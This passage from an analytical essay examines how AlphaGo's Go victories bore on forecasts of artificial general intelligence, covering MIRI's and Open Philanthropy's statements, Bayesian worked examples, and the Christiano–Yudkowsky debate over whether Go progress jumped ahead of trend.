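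The objector answered that a laptop runs a spreadsheet and a video game on the same circuitry. Shared hardware does not show that two tasks need the same software, and one program may be far harder to write than the other. The defender accepted the comparison but argued that if the cortex is general-purpose hardware, the brain must learn its programs from experience, and a good enough artificial learner could do the same.

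They disagree about whether training an artificial network resembles how the cortex learns, and neither of them had evidence on that point. The cortex could be uniform and still use a much better learning method than AlphaGo's. In that case, progress at vision and Go would be weak evidence about the tasks that only the better method can handle.

The discussion then turned to whether neural networks need far more data than people. One participant estimated that a 30-year-old professional from East Asia has played for about 40,000 hours and, counting games from books and magazines, has seen between 100,000 and a million games. AlphaGo trained on 160,000 human games, so the amounts looked similar. The same participant thought the real difference was speed, since a machine could fit a lifetime of Go into a couple of weeks. They also thought that an AI trained to be an expert programmer could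 be much closer than people think.

Others doubted the estimate for humans. Seeing 100,000 games in ten years would mean 27 games a day, although full-time Go students may come close to that. The comparison also leaves out the self-play games used to train the value network. There were at least thirty times as many of these as the highest estimate for a professional, although the network learned from only one position in each. Another commenter pointed out that humans can draw an important lesson from one game. AlphaGo's policy network, by contrast, went over each position from human games roughly 200 times.

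Programming came up again in an exchange about a small neural network that had learned to produce text resembling computer code. An admirer of the network noted that it had never run a program or been taught English, and thought networks that write usable code were some way off, "but not multiple decades." A sceptic replied that a simple table of which character tends to follow the previous 20 also produces fairly legible code. The network did better at indenting lines and matching brackets, but that seemed a long way from writing working code. The admirer's guess held up better, since language models were writing usable code within a few years.

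### Shpitser's criticism

Ilya Shpitser, who worked in machine learning, was the sharpest critic in *[Link] AlphaGo*. He congratulated DeepMind, but when others pressed him on how much the result should change a person's timeline, he answered "very little in a sooner direction". His only reason for any change was that someone had got a complex thing to work. He declined to give numbers for his own timeline and said only that it was centred "fairly far out".

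Shpitser considered Go a toy problem because it avoids the physical world, along with the hardware, laws and economics that anyone building a car or a robot has to deal with. He compared AlphaGo to working out the ideal rocket equation, which still leaves the rocket to be built. He found self-driving cars more interesting than Go programs, the reverse of Yudkowsky's ranking. He would worry if money and talent went into systems that act intelligently in the real world, with companies improving them step by step. Yudkowsky was looking for evidence that intelligence is simple, whereas Shpitser expected most of the difficulty to be in engineering, where an elegant result on a board game would not help much.

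One reader asked him whether a long failure to beat humans at Go would have been evidence that AI was far away. If so, success has to count as evidence that it is nearer. Shpitser replied that he knew the law of iterated expectations, the theorem behind the question. It requires a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the news, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a program has a probability q of winning, then

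q × (rise after a win) = (1 - q) × (fall after no win)

Someone who gave a win a 30% chance, as Metaculus users did for 2016, would have to raise their probability of early AGI after a win about 2.3 times as much (0.7/0.3) as they would lower it after a year without one. At 90%, the rise would be a ninth of the fall. The theorem fixes only the ratio of the two changes, so both can be tiny. "Very little" is therefore a consistent answer, as long as Shpitser would also have changed his estimate very little if Go had remained unbeaten.

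Shpitser was more troubled by how readers were reaching their conclusions. He complained that few of them had cited expert opinion as their reason for changing their minds, and he thought they were doing so because of something Yudkowsky had said on Facebook. He believed people should start from expert opinion on almost everything, and he saw no unusual record of successful prediction that would justify trusting Yudkowsky instead. He also pointed out that MIRI depended on donations, and therefore on people taking the danger from AI seriously, and he asked whether any evidence would lead Yudkowsky to stop urgently asking for money.

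A reader replied that they had responded to an argument, since Yudkowsky had given a good reason to think the result important. Someone else observed that readers had upvoted strong criticisms of Yudkowsky's view, which would be surprising if the community simply deferred to him. The person who first asked how big a deal AlphaGo was wrote later that Yudkowsky's commentary had convinced them to worry, but it may have convinced them because of its reasons or because of who wrote it.

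Another defence was that Yudkowsky did not treat every advance in AI as alarming. He had dismissed self-driving cars and had named Go as a warning sign in advance. Naming it in advance counts in his favour, because it is harder to choose a sign to suit the news before the news arrives. But he had named it only in private, so readers could not check how he had worded it or how many other signs he had named.

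One commenter argued that Yudkowsky did not contradict the experts, since surveys of AI researchers gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 2040 for a 50% chance. This did not answer Shpitser's question, which was how much a Go program should change what a person already believed. The surveys cannot settle that because they predate AlphaGo.

### Views at Open Philanthropy

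On 6 May 2016, two months after the match in Seoul, the Open Philanthropy Project published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). The grant-making organisation was about to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

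Karnofsky's main uncertainty, which was close to Yudkowsky's, was whether AI would require a very large number of specialised insights or whether a few broadly useful methods might lead to rapid progress on most intellectual tasks. He associated the second view with the idea that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms, and he thought neuroscience was compatible with either. He thought most past progress in AI had looked specialised, but that recent deep learning work had provided more evidence for broad methods. In his view, one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

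His list of recent advances included AlphaGo, along with image recognition, speech recognition and the spread of deep learning to new tasks, including the Atari games. Like Yudkowsky, he left out self-driving cars. His advisers had picked advances that impressed academic AI researchers, and self-driving cars were not among them. But he called it "debatable" whether AlphaGo was surprising or a major leap, given the investment and hardware behind it.

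Karnofsky could doubt Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo was far above the trend and still treat the result as evidence for broad methods. That inference depends mostly on whether the same kind of learning works on many unrelated problems. AlphaGo added one difficult problem, but the Atari games and the progress in vision and speech were stronger evidence of breadth. The trend claim still matters because people would have had little reason to change their timelines if AI had mastered Go on schedule, using a method that everybody expected to succeed.

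Karnofsky gave no estimate from before the match, so the 10% figure does not show how much AlphaGo changed his view. He based the figure largely on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems in AI remained unsolved.

His colleague Luke Muehlhauser revised a review of AI forecasts in April, May and July 2016 without mentioning AlphaGo. He gave a 70% chance that AI able to do most human jobs was 10 to 120 years away, and said even that range was unstable. The omission is weak evidence of what he thought of AlphaGo, because he was reviewing surveys, hardware trends and past predictions, and a single result did not fit any of these.

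Muehlhauser had sometimes changed another person's mind about one part of their reasoning, such as how much weight to give past failures of AI forecasting, and found that their overall timeline estimate hardly moved. He suspected that the reasons people discussed were often not the ones that had produced their timelines, and acknowledged that this might be true of his own.

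## How far did MIRI change its forecast, and how large a change could Go justify?

On 30 April 2017, thirteen months after the match in Seoul, MIRI announced that its senior staff had reassessed how far off AGI was and now thought shorter timelines more likely than before. The announcement, in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), was part of a post about the organisation's plans for the year. MIRI gave four reasons:

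1. AI research had become more visibly exciting and better funded, so more of the most talented people would probably go into it.
2. AGI was getting more attention from scholars, and leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR (Facebook's AI laboratory) had made it their stated goal.
3. Research groups associated with AGI were showing much clearer signs of profitability.
4. Successes like AlphaGo indicated that it was easier than people might have expected to outperform top humans in domains like Go without any new conceptual breakthroughs. This lowered MIRI's estimate of how many significant breakthroughs it would take to rival humans in other domains.

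MIRI called the list "far from exhaustive" and did not say how much each reason had contributed. AlphaGo is the only item about how hard AGI is to build, and the others concern money, talent and attention. The reasons also overlap, because a famous victory by a Google-owned company will attract money and talent to AI.

MIRI explained in a footnote that AlphaGo was news because it showed that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles" when scaled up to a task as difficult for humans, and as dependent on pattern recognition, as professional Go. MIRI did not see the program as a large conceptual advance. The LessWrong commenter who dismissed AlphaGo as old techniques plus scale had described it in much the same way but drawn the opposite conclusion.

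It is debatable whether AlphaGo succeeded without a new idea. According to Brundage, DeepMind claimed value networks, policy networks and the way they work with tree search as its contributions. Gwern Branwen thought progress in Go had continued only because somebody found a new method. If he was right, AlphaGo is weaker evidence that other domains can progress without new ideas. MIRI could reply that a new combination of familiar parts is too small to count as a significant breakthrough. But it never defined that term, so its estimate of how many breakthroughs remain is hard to check.

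### The size of the change

MIRI described its new forecast only in words. Its researchers had no consensus on timelines, but their aggregated estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on scenarios in which nobody has developed AGI by, for example, 2035. On average, they now gave "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had "a year or two ago."

How much of the change to credit to Go depends on the baseline. Nobody outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo two years before the statement, but Lee Sedol had already lost to it a year later. If the comparison is with April 2016, the staff either took a long time to work out what the match implied or changed their minds mostly because of something else.

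MIRI drew two conclusions for its own work. It would rely more on its relationships with existing AGI groups, since new ones would have less time to appear, and it would favour research suited to a world where AGI resembles present-day machine learning. It had already been moving towards both for other reasons. Its later work is a poor guide to how far the forecast had moved. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the organisation took up research that relied more on programming and experiments, but cut back its agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, which it had found less tractable than its other work.

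### "In the space of a few months"

MIRI also claimed in the footnote that algorithms had gone from being unable to beat the worst human professionals in standard play to dominating the very best "in the space of a few months". The match record allows several interpretations of this claim.

| Result against top players | Time since the first win over a professional (October 2015) |
|---|---|
| 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 months |
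| 60–0 against professionals online, January 2017 | 15 months |
| 3–0 against Ke Jie, May 2017 (after MIRI's statement) | 19 months |

"A few months" is accurate only if a 4–1 win counts as dominating the very best players. The 60 online wins, which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* called a "crushing" streak, fit "dominating" better.

The starting point is a bigger problem because AlphaGo was not "incapable of winning" in October 2015, when it beat Fan Hui 5–0. The climb MIRI described must have begun earlier. The last well-known sign of the old weakness is Crazy Stone's game against Norimoto Yoda in early 2014, when the program needed a four-stone head start. The climb therefore took between five months and two years if it ended in Seoul, and between fifteen months and three years if it ended with the online games.

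This error barely weakens MIRI's inference about breakthroughs. If existing techniques were enough for Go, that is true whether the improvement took five months or two years. The speed matters more to the argument about takeoff.

### What MIRI and Yudkowsky added later in 2017

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event before AGI will make it obvious to everyone that AGI is near. He cited an experiment in which students sat in a room that was filling with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. He thought a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Before AGI, he expected only signs that, like the smoke, people can always argue about.

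AlphaGo was his main example of possible smoke. He wrote that people mostly learned from Deep Blue's win that a machine can play chess without techniques that generalise easily, whereas AlphaGo looked more like fairly general techniques applied to the special case of Go. He concluded that available methods would probably go further towards generality than he had expected, although he thought AlphaGo's method obviously does not scale to AGI. He also "updated significantly" towards thinking that the learning ability of the human cortex is easier to match than he had thought, repeating the argument of his January 2016 post.

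Yudkowsky did not use AlphaGo's win to predict a date for AGI. He wrote that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might find that a computer winning the Go championship reliably comes ten years before AGI, but that nobody knows whether this is so. He expected the number of further insights AGI needs to remain hard to guess until AGI was very close, even after the next breakthrough. MIRI opened a newsletter with this passage.

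Yudkowsky's remarks are compatible with MIRI's statement in April, because an estimate of the number of missing breakthroughs can fall and still be very uncertain. But turning that number into a date also requires an estimate of how often breakthroughs arrive. Suppose they arrive at random, on average once every ten years. The chance of getting at least three in the 18 years from 2017 to 2035 is 27%, and the chance of getting at least two is 54%, so removing one breakthrough from a list of three would double the probability of AGI by 2035. Nobody knows the rate, however, and if it were once every thirty years, those chances would be 2% and 12%.

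One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. You still expect to need 20 more rolls, however many you have already made. By this analogy, the Go result should change a person's timeline only if it is evidence that the die has fewer sides than they thought.

Most of Yudkowsky's essay argues against trusting confident timelines. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In a 2017 survey, AI researchers who were asked when machines could automate every occupation gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave a 50% chance within 44 years. (A reader suggested that the first group had just estimated dates for several other occupations and wanted their last answer to be consistent.) Yudkowsky used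 these examples against people who were sure that AGI was decades away, but the examples also count against anyone who infers a short timeline from a Go match.

In the comments, one reader asked who had previously named Go as something they expected to see shortly before AGI, as he claimed people had. The reader had heard only the prediction that Go would take ten more years. Another replied that Go had been on their own list and that AI's success at it had made them "far more worried", though less than many people they knew.

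In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) mentioned neither Go nor a date for AGI, and referred readers to the April statement and Yudkowsky's essay for its "new views". Its review of the year, published in November 2018, gave no figure either. "Moderately higher" is therefore the most precise public description of the change.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows what a given change commits a person to believing. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

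new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that AGI arrives by 2035, and the evidence is that a program beats one of the best Go players by 2016. The numbers below are illustrative, and neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky published any.

Someone who assigns a 20% probability to AGI by 2035 has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If they think an early Go win is twice as probable in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, the win doubles their odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5/1.5, or 33%. If they think it is 1.25 times as probable, their odds rise to 0.3125, which is a probability of 24%.

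| Probability before | Ratio of 1.25 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 45% | 57% | 73% |

Both 24% and 33% could fairly count as "moderately higher" than 20%, and both leave most of the probability on later dates. MIRI also had three reasons besides AlphaGo for changing its forecast. If all four together had a likelihood ratio of 2, and each contributed equally and independently, AlphaGo's share would be the fourth root of 2, or about 1.19. AlphaGo alone would then have raised a 20% estimate to about 23%.

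### What sets the ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an early Go win in a world with AGI by 2035, divided by its probability in a world where AGI is far off. The first probability cannot exceed 100%, so if the second is 50%, the ratio can be at most 2.

Two people can be equally surprised by an early Go win and still have reason to change their forecasts by different amounts. For example, two people might both start at 20% for AGI by 2035 and both give the win a 30% chance. If the first thought the win 50% likely if AGI was coming by 2035 and 25% likely if not, their likelihood ratio is 2, and they should move to 33%. If the second put those figures at about 36% and 29%, their ratio is 1.25, and they should move only to 24%. So resolving the dispute over whether experts expected the win would not establish how much it should have changed anyone's timeline.

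History gives some reason to think that programs win at games even when AGI is far away. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and there was still no AGI twenty years later, a gap at least as long as the one between AlphaGo and 2035. The objection in *[Link] AlphaGo* that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much" bears on the ratio for this reason.

Yudkowsky himself also argued that people are unsure how much thinking a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that AI systems master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Go could be one of those tasks. This makes early successes less informative than they look.

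Yudkowsky answered by describing the evidence more narrowly. In 2016 a program won at Go with fairly general learning methods, and Deep Blue is not a precedent for that, though the backgammon program TD-Gammon is one that complicates his argument. The narrower event is less likely if AGI is far off, which raises the ratio. How much it rises depends on how general the methods were. Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo's design and training drew on the Go expertise of researchers such as David Silver and Aja Huang. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari algorithm to Go and got the same result. People who think board games reveal little about general intelligence would put the ratio close to 1 however the evidence is described.

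The ratio also depends on what a person had already taken into account. When several results bear on the same hypothesis, their ratios multiply, but each one has to be worked out given the results before it. Suppose everything deep learning achieved from 2012 to 2016 has a combined ratio of 2, and success at image recognition and Atari games accounts for a factor of 1.6. That leaves 2/1.6, or 1.25, for Go. A person who started at 20% in 2012 should have reached 29% before AlphaGo and 33% after it. If they used a ratio of 2 for Go alone, they would reach 44%, because they would be counting the general success of neural networks twice.

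MIRI had seen more cautious assessments of AI progress in the same period. A newsletter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, summarised two of them. The data scientist Sarah Constantin argued that deep learning had produced faster progress than the earlier trend in image and speech recognition, but not in strategy games. Anyone who agreed with her should have based any change in their forecast mostly on the image and speech results. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, saw an AI revolution under way but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI."

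### Brundage's tests

A person can make this kind of reasoning easier to check by saying in advance which results should change their mind. The day before the Seoul match, Brundage named three that should raise confidence in modern AI methods:

- AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
- A program reaches comparable strength through self-play alone.
- Value and policy networks reach superhuman level in other games.

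He also wrote that a loss to Lee might mean deep reinforcement learning and more hardware were less suited to some aspects of cognition than people had thought. All three results followed, the last two in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

Unlike Yudkowsky's private warning about Go, Brundage's list was public. But some of the tests were harder than others. Forecasting sites already gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance against Lee, so by the theorem Shpitser cited, a win should have moved people's confidence in the methods only about half as much as a loss. Hassabis had also said publicly that DeepMind might try training by self-play alone. Programs had been beating the best humans at chess for years, so the news was that a version of AlphaGo's method could do it too. MIRI's newsletter described AlphaZero as a generalisation of the AlphaGo algorithm.

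Brundage's list concerned how well the methods scale and how many tasks they suit. He did not connect it to a date for AGI. He wrote that progress so far had mostly produced general approaches for building narrow systems, and that this does not imply much progress towards general systems. General systems would need, among other things, transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to do better at another. He thought transfer learning had not yet had its "Atari/AlphaGo moment".

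He expected that to change soon, and in January 2017 he gave a 70% chance that researchers would achieve something "really impressive" in transfer learning by the end of the year. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, marked this as wrong after consulting a specialist, Sebastian Ruder, who saw significant progress but no single achievement that most experts would pick out. His forecast about a step towards general systems therefore failed in the same year that the methods passed two of his tests. However, one year is a short trial, so the failure is weak evidence about later years.

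All of Brundage's errors for 2017 were overestimates of progress, including those on speech recognition, StarCraft and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Some of his forecasts could only have been wrong in that direction, because he had set no upper limit. His overall score was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. (The score is 0.21 without a forecast that he counted after saying he would leave it out.) He suspected that he had trusted a few optimistic experts too much, partly because he spent so much time with people who worry about AI's effects on society, some of them because they expect fast progress. His forecasts were better where he had extended a measured trend, as he had with Atari scores.

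## Did Go performance jump ahead of its trend?

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found, from the available data, that the best Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year. Whether AlphaGo jumped ahead of that trend matters most for takeoff speed, because a sudden gain at Go is some reason to expect sudden gains elsewhere. It also matters for timelines, because Yudkowsky's January 2016 argument assumed that AlphaGo was far above the trend.

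### The record before AlphaGo

MIRI published Grace's report almost two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so the report could not have been designed to make AlphaGo look ordinary. According to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, its purpose was to better understand the economics of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

In the report's longest series, David Fotland and the contributors to Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, guessed how strong programs had been in each year back to the 1980s. Fotland warned that the early data were poor, because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

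In the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, the winning program played young trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan, and the prize was larger if the program won with a smaller head start. From these results, Grace found that programs improved by a bit under one stone a year, but that progress was "jumpy." The record head start fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and during another period it didn't change for three years.

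Even these results are unreliable. Nick Wedd, who kept a list of matches between humans and programs on computer-go.info, warned that a person who plays the same program many times can learn to exploit its weaknesses. In 1995, two of three trainees lost to the program HandTalk after giving it a 13-stone handicap. In 1998, Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker player at 5 kyu, gave HandTalk 20 stones and won, although he played the commercial version, which may have been weaker. Wedd thought that learning to exploit a program was less of a problem from 2008 on, because programs using Monte Carlo methods play partly at random.

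The best data come from programs' rated games on KGS. Grace found that one version of Zen improved by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. The dates at which Zen reached each rank show less steady progress.

| Date | Zen's rank on KGS |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | 3 dan |
| By mid-2011 | 5 dan |
| March 2012 | 6 dan |
| January 2016 | 7 dan, briefly |
| June 2016 | 8 dan |

Zen gained three ranks in the 19 months to March 2012, or 1.9 dan a year. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one member recalled that many people had expected programs to stall after reaching the dan ranks, and noted that they hadn't. The member thought that even two years to gain the next rank would be a major slowdown. Zen took 46 months, a rate of 0.26 dan a year.

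Some players doubted that the ranks meant much. In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010), a forum member described watching The Many Faces of Go, a program ranked 1 dan, repeatedly play out a losing ladder that a 15-kyu beginner should have recognised. When Zen reached 5 dan, a participant in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* asked why a computer had failed to beat a low-dan player the previous winter. The player was probably John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, who beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010 to settle a bet. But Tromp lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012.

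### What the matches against professionals add

Wedd's list makes it possible to check the KGS ranks against games with professionals. To put all the games on one scale, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* assumes that a 9-dan professional plays at amateur 9 dan and that a head start of n stones is worth n - ½ ranks. On this scale, a program that beats a 9-dan professional with a four-stone head start plays at about 5.5 dan (9 - 3.5).

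| Date | Program | 9-dan professional | Head start | Result for the program | Implied rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya | 4 stones | won | at least 5.5 dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 stones | won | at least 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun | 4 stones | won | at least 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun | 3 stones | lost | below 6.5 dan |
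| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi | 3 stones | won | at least 6.5 dan |
| July 2016 | Zen | Cho Hye-yeon | 2 stones | won | at least 7.5 dan |
| Late 2016 | Zen | Cho Chikun | none | lost 1–2 | close to 9 dan |

Each of the rows with a head start records a single game, so the implied ranks are rough. But progress clearly slowed, since programs needed four stones in 2012 and still needed four in 2015. Games without a head start against strong amateurs fit this pattern. Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

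The end of the slowdown overlapped with AlphaGo's development. Wedd dates programmers' interest in deep convolutional networks, the kind AlphaGo used, to late 2014. Brundage reported that Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three ranks within a few months and reached a solid 5 dan. He also wrote that Zen's brief spell at 7 dan reportedly came from adding neural networks. He thought these gains slightly reduced AlphaGo's lead but did not eliminate it. Progress in programs outside DeepMind would probably have sped up again without AlphaGo, but nobody can tell by how much, because their developers could read DeepMind's paper after January 2016.

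On Wedd's scale, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol close to when the older trend would have predicted. At one stone a year from 5.5 dan in March 2012, programs would have reached 9 dan in September 2015, six months before the match in Seoul. Starting from 5.5 dan in March 2015 instead, the same rate gives 9 dan in September 2018, which would make AlphaGo two and a half years early. But the scale can't measure how far above 9 dan AlphaGo was, and Elo ratings give larger gaps between amateurs and professionals than Wedd's conversion does.

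### Christiano's calculation

In a September 2021 online discussion with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano made the most detailed attempt to estimate how far ahead of the trend DeepMind's programs were. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to improve fast but fairly continuously, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published the transcript.

Christiano first measured progress in stones. He applied Grace's rate of one stone a year to the period from 1980 to 2015, although her data end in 2013. He said programs had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from extra computing power during play. That roughly matches the trend. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger still, a gap that more computing power could close. He concluded that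 beating them was "really just not a big discontinuity."

He then said that this understated the jump, because the AlphaGo of 2015 was a prototype and still improving fast. He thought it fairer to look at the finished product, which he called AlphaZero, though the ratings he cited come from the AlphaGo Zero paper. It was about 8 stones stronger than the 2015 version, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about 3 stones to computing power and suggested that DeepMind was 6 years ahead of schedule, then rounded this down to 5 because DeepMind's ratings were probably a little inflated.

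DeepMind's published ratings support most of these inputs. If one stone is worth 230 Elo points, the version that beat Fan Hui (3,144) was 5.3 stones stronger than Crazy Stone (1,929). The same program running on a single machine (2,890) was 4.2 stones stronger than Crazy Stone, so the additional hardware added about one stone, the amount Christiano assigned to computing power. AlphaGo Zero (5,185) was 8.9 stones stronger than the version that beat Fan Hui.

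After Yudkowsky objected to the use of stones, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo points:

years ahead = (gain in Elo) / (Elo gained per year) - (years elapsed)

He estimated that performance had gained about 3,200 points since 2012, compared with about 200 points a year before then. By that estimate, DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in 5, putting it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least 2 years for hardware and some more for inflated ratings, leaving 7 to 9 years. In a later edit, he wrote that his best guess was probably 10. He acknowledged that this was "a lot bigger than 5" and that he had also understated the gain needed to reach Lee Sedol's level.

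Two changes account for the difference between 6 years and 9. One stone a year is 230 Elo points a year, which makes 3,200 points equal to 13.9 years of progress instead of 16. He also subtracted 2 years for hardware instead of 3. Neither change came from new information about the programs.

### How the answer depends on the inputs

The table below changes one of Christiano's inputs at a time. It leaves out his deduction for hardware, which would lower every figure for DeepMind's programs.

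| Assumption | Gain in Elo | Elo per year | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's figures | 3,200 | 200 | 5 | 11 |
| Earlier rate was one stone a year | 3,200 | 230 | 5 | 9 |
| Earlier rate was Zen's from August 2010 to March 2012 | 3,200 | 436 | 5 | 2 |
| Earlier rate was Zen's from August 2010 to January 2016 | 3,200 | 170 | 5 | 14 |
| Half of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee is an artefact of its ratings | 2,477 | 200 | 5 | 7 |
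| The clock starts in October 2015 | 3,200 | 200 | 2 | 14 |
| Only progress up to the Lee Sedol match counts | 1,810 | 200 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Only progress up to the Fan Hui match counts | 1,215 | 200 | 3 | 3 |

The starting date is uncertain because Christiano did not name the 2012 program he meant. AlphaGo Zero is rated 3,256 points above Crazy Stone, so he was probably using a rating close to Crazy Stone's. But DeepMind published that rating in January 2016. If Crazy Stone was as strong in 2012 as in 2015, both starting dates are defensible. In that case, programs had made no progress for three years, and someone extending the line from 2015 would have had a later starting point.

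The choice of program makes at least as much difference. Yudkowsky had put the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at least a decade ahead of the trend, but by Christiano's method it was about 3 years ahead. The 10-year figure fits AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced 21 months after Yudkowsky's post.

Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity of interest. Christiano's estimate puts Go at that threshold, but only if all of DeepMind's progress from 2015 to 2017 counts as one jump. The individual steps came months apart, and each was worth less than ten years. At 200 points a year, the step from Crazy Stone to the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was worth 6 years, the step to AlphaGo Lee 3 years, the step to AlphaGo Master 5.6 years, and the step to AlphaGo Zero 1.6 years.

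A slower earlier rate would change that conclusion. Zen gained one rank, or 230 points, between March 2012 and January 2016, which is 60 points a year. At that rate, the step from Crazy Stone to the first AlphaGo would by itself have taken 20 years. Gwern Branwen's observation that tree-search programs had stalled therefore bears on the size of the jump as well as its cause. AlphaGo continues the trend only if the average includes the years before 2012, when Monte Carlo tree search was new and programs were improving quickly.

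### Did Christiano choose a convenient measure?

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones. He argued that Elo is the obvious measure, and that someone who goes back and recalculates in stones may have "fiddle[d] their hindsight" until they found a measure that made events look predictable. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like if it were measured in pawn handicaps. Going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years also seemed to him an enormous leap, and he wondered whether programs had really been 5 dan or had earned the rank under narrow conditions such as fast games.

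Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, using DeepMind's conversion, which he didn't entirely believe either. Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano also pointed out that the graph he had used was not made with hindsight and dated from 2014. (Grace's report is from December 2013, which helps his case slightly.)

The records support Christiano's claim that programs were 5 dan. When Zen beat Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, each side had three hours, so Zen's rank did not depend on fast games.

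Yudkowsky had a better case on the size of the leap. By Wedd's conversion, the programs of 2012 were 3.5 stones weaker than a 9-dan professional. By DeepMind's Elo conversion, Crazy Stone was 6.8 stones weaker than Lee. The two differ because strong players turn a small advantage into a win more reliably than weak players do, so an extra stone is worth more Elo points among professionals. Measuring by handicap therefore makes progress near the top look smaller. Christiano had avoided this problem by defining stones in Elo points, but his remark that the best humans were only one or two stones beyond AlphaGo relied on how close together the professional ranks are. He conceded part of this in his correction about Lee's level.

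Measuring progress in Elo also affects how sudden it looks. Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in absolute scores. A steady gain of 200 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(200/400), or about 3.2, every year. If a program improved at this rate and played the world champion once a year, then after decades of almost certain defeat, its chance of winning would rise from 9% to 91% in four years, as it went from 400 points behind to 400 points ahead. Someone who followed only the championship matches would see a sudden change, even though the program's rating had risen in a straight line.

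Yudkowsky made a broader version of this point a week before the Go exchange, while responding to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). AlphaGo had plenty of technical precursors, he said, but their playing strength would not form a smooth line on a graph. He was disputing the assumption that a system with 95% of the ideas will have something like 95% of the ability.

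The KGS record partly contradicts him. Darkforest and the experimental version of Zen used neural networks and played better than earlier programs, so AlphaGo did have precursors on the graph. But the gap was still large. If Zen's 7-dan version was one stone stronger than Crazy Stone, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was more than four stones stronger than that version of Zen.

### An innovation or an industry

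Christiano accepted that DeepMind had jumped ahead at Go but denied that this was much evidence about AGI. He thought DeepMind could make so much progress because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go." Small teams had written nearly all the Go programs on Grace's list, which fits his explanation. Christiano argued that when a technology becomes important, many people work on it and make the small improvements one after another, leaving less for a newcomer to gain all at once. Astral Codex Ten summarises him as expecting far fewer jumps like AlphaGo if AI attracts trillions of dollars.

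Yudkowsky doubted that investors are so far-sighted. During the discussion, markets were falling because of the debts of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for several weeks. He asked why investors should find every profitable step towards AGI in good time if heavily traded markets can react that late. Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky called a move of about 2% noise and said he had meant the wider swings.

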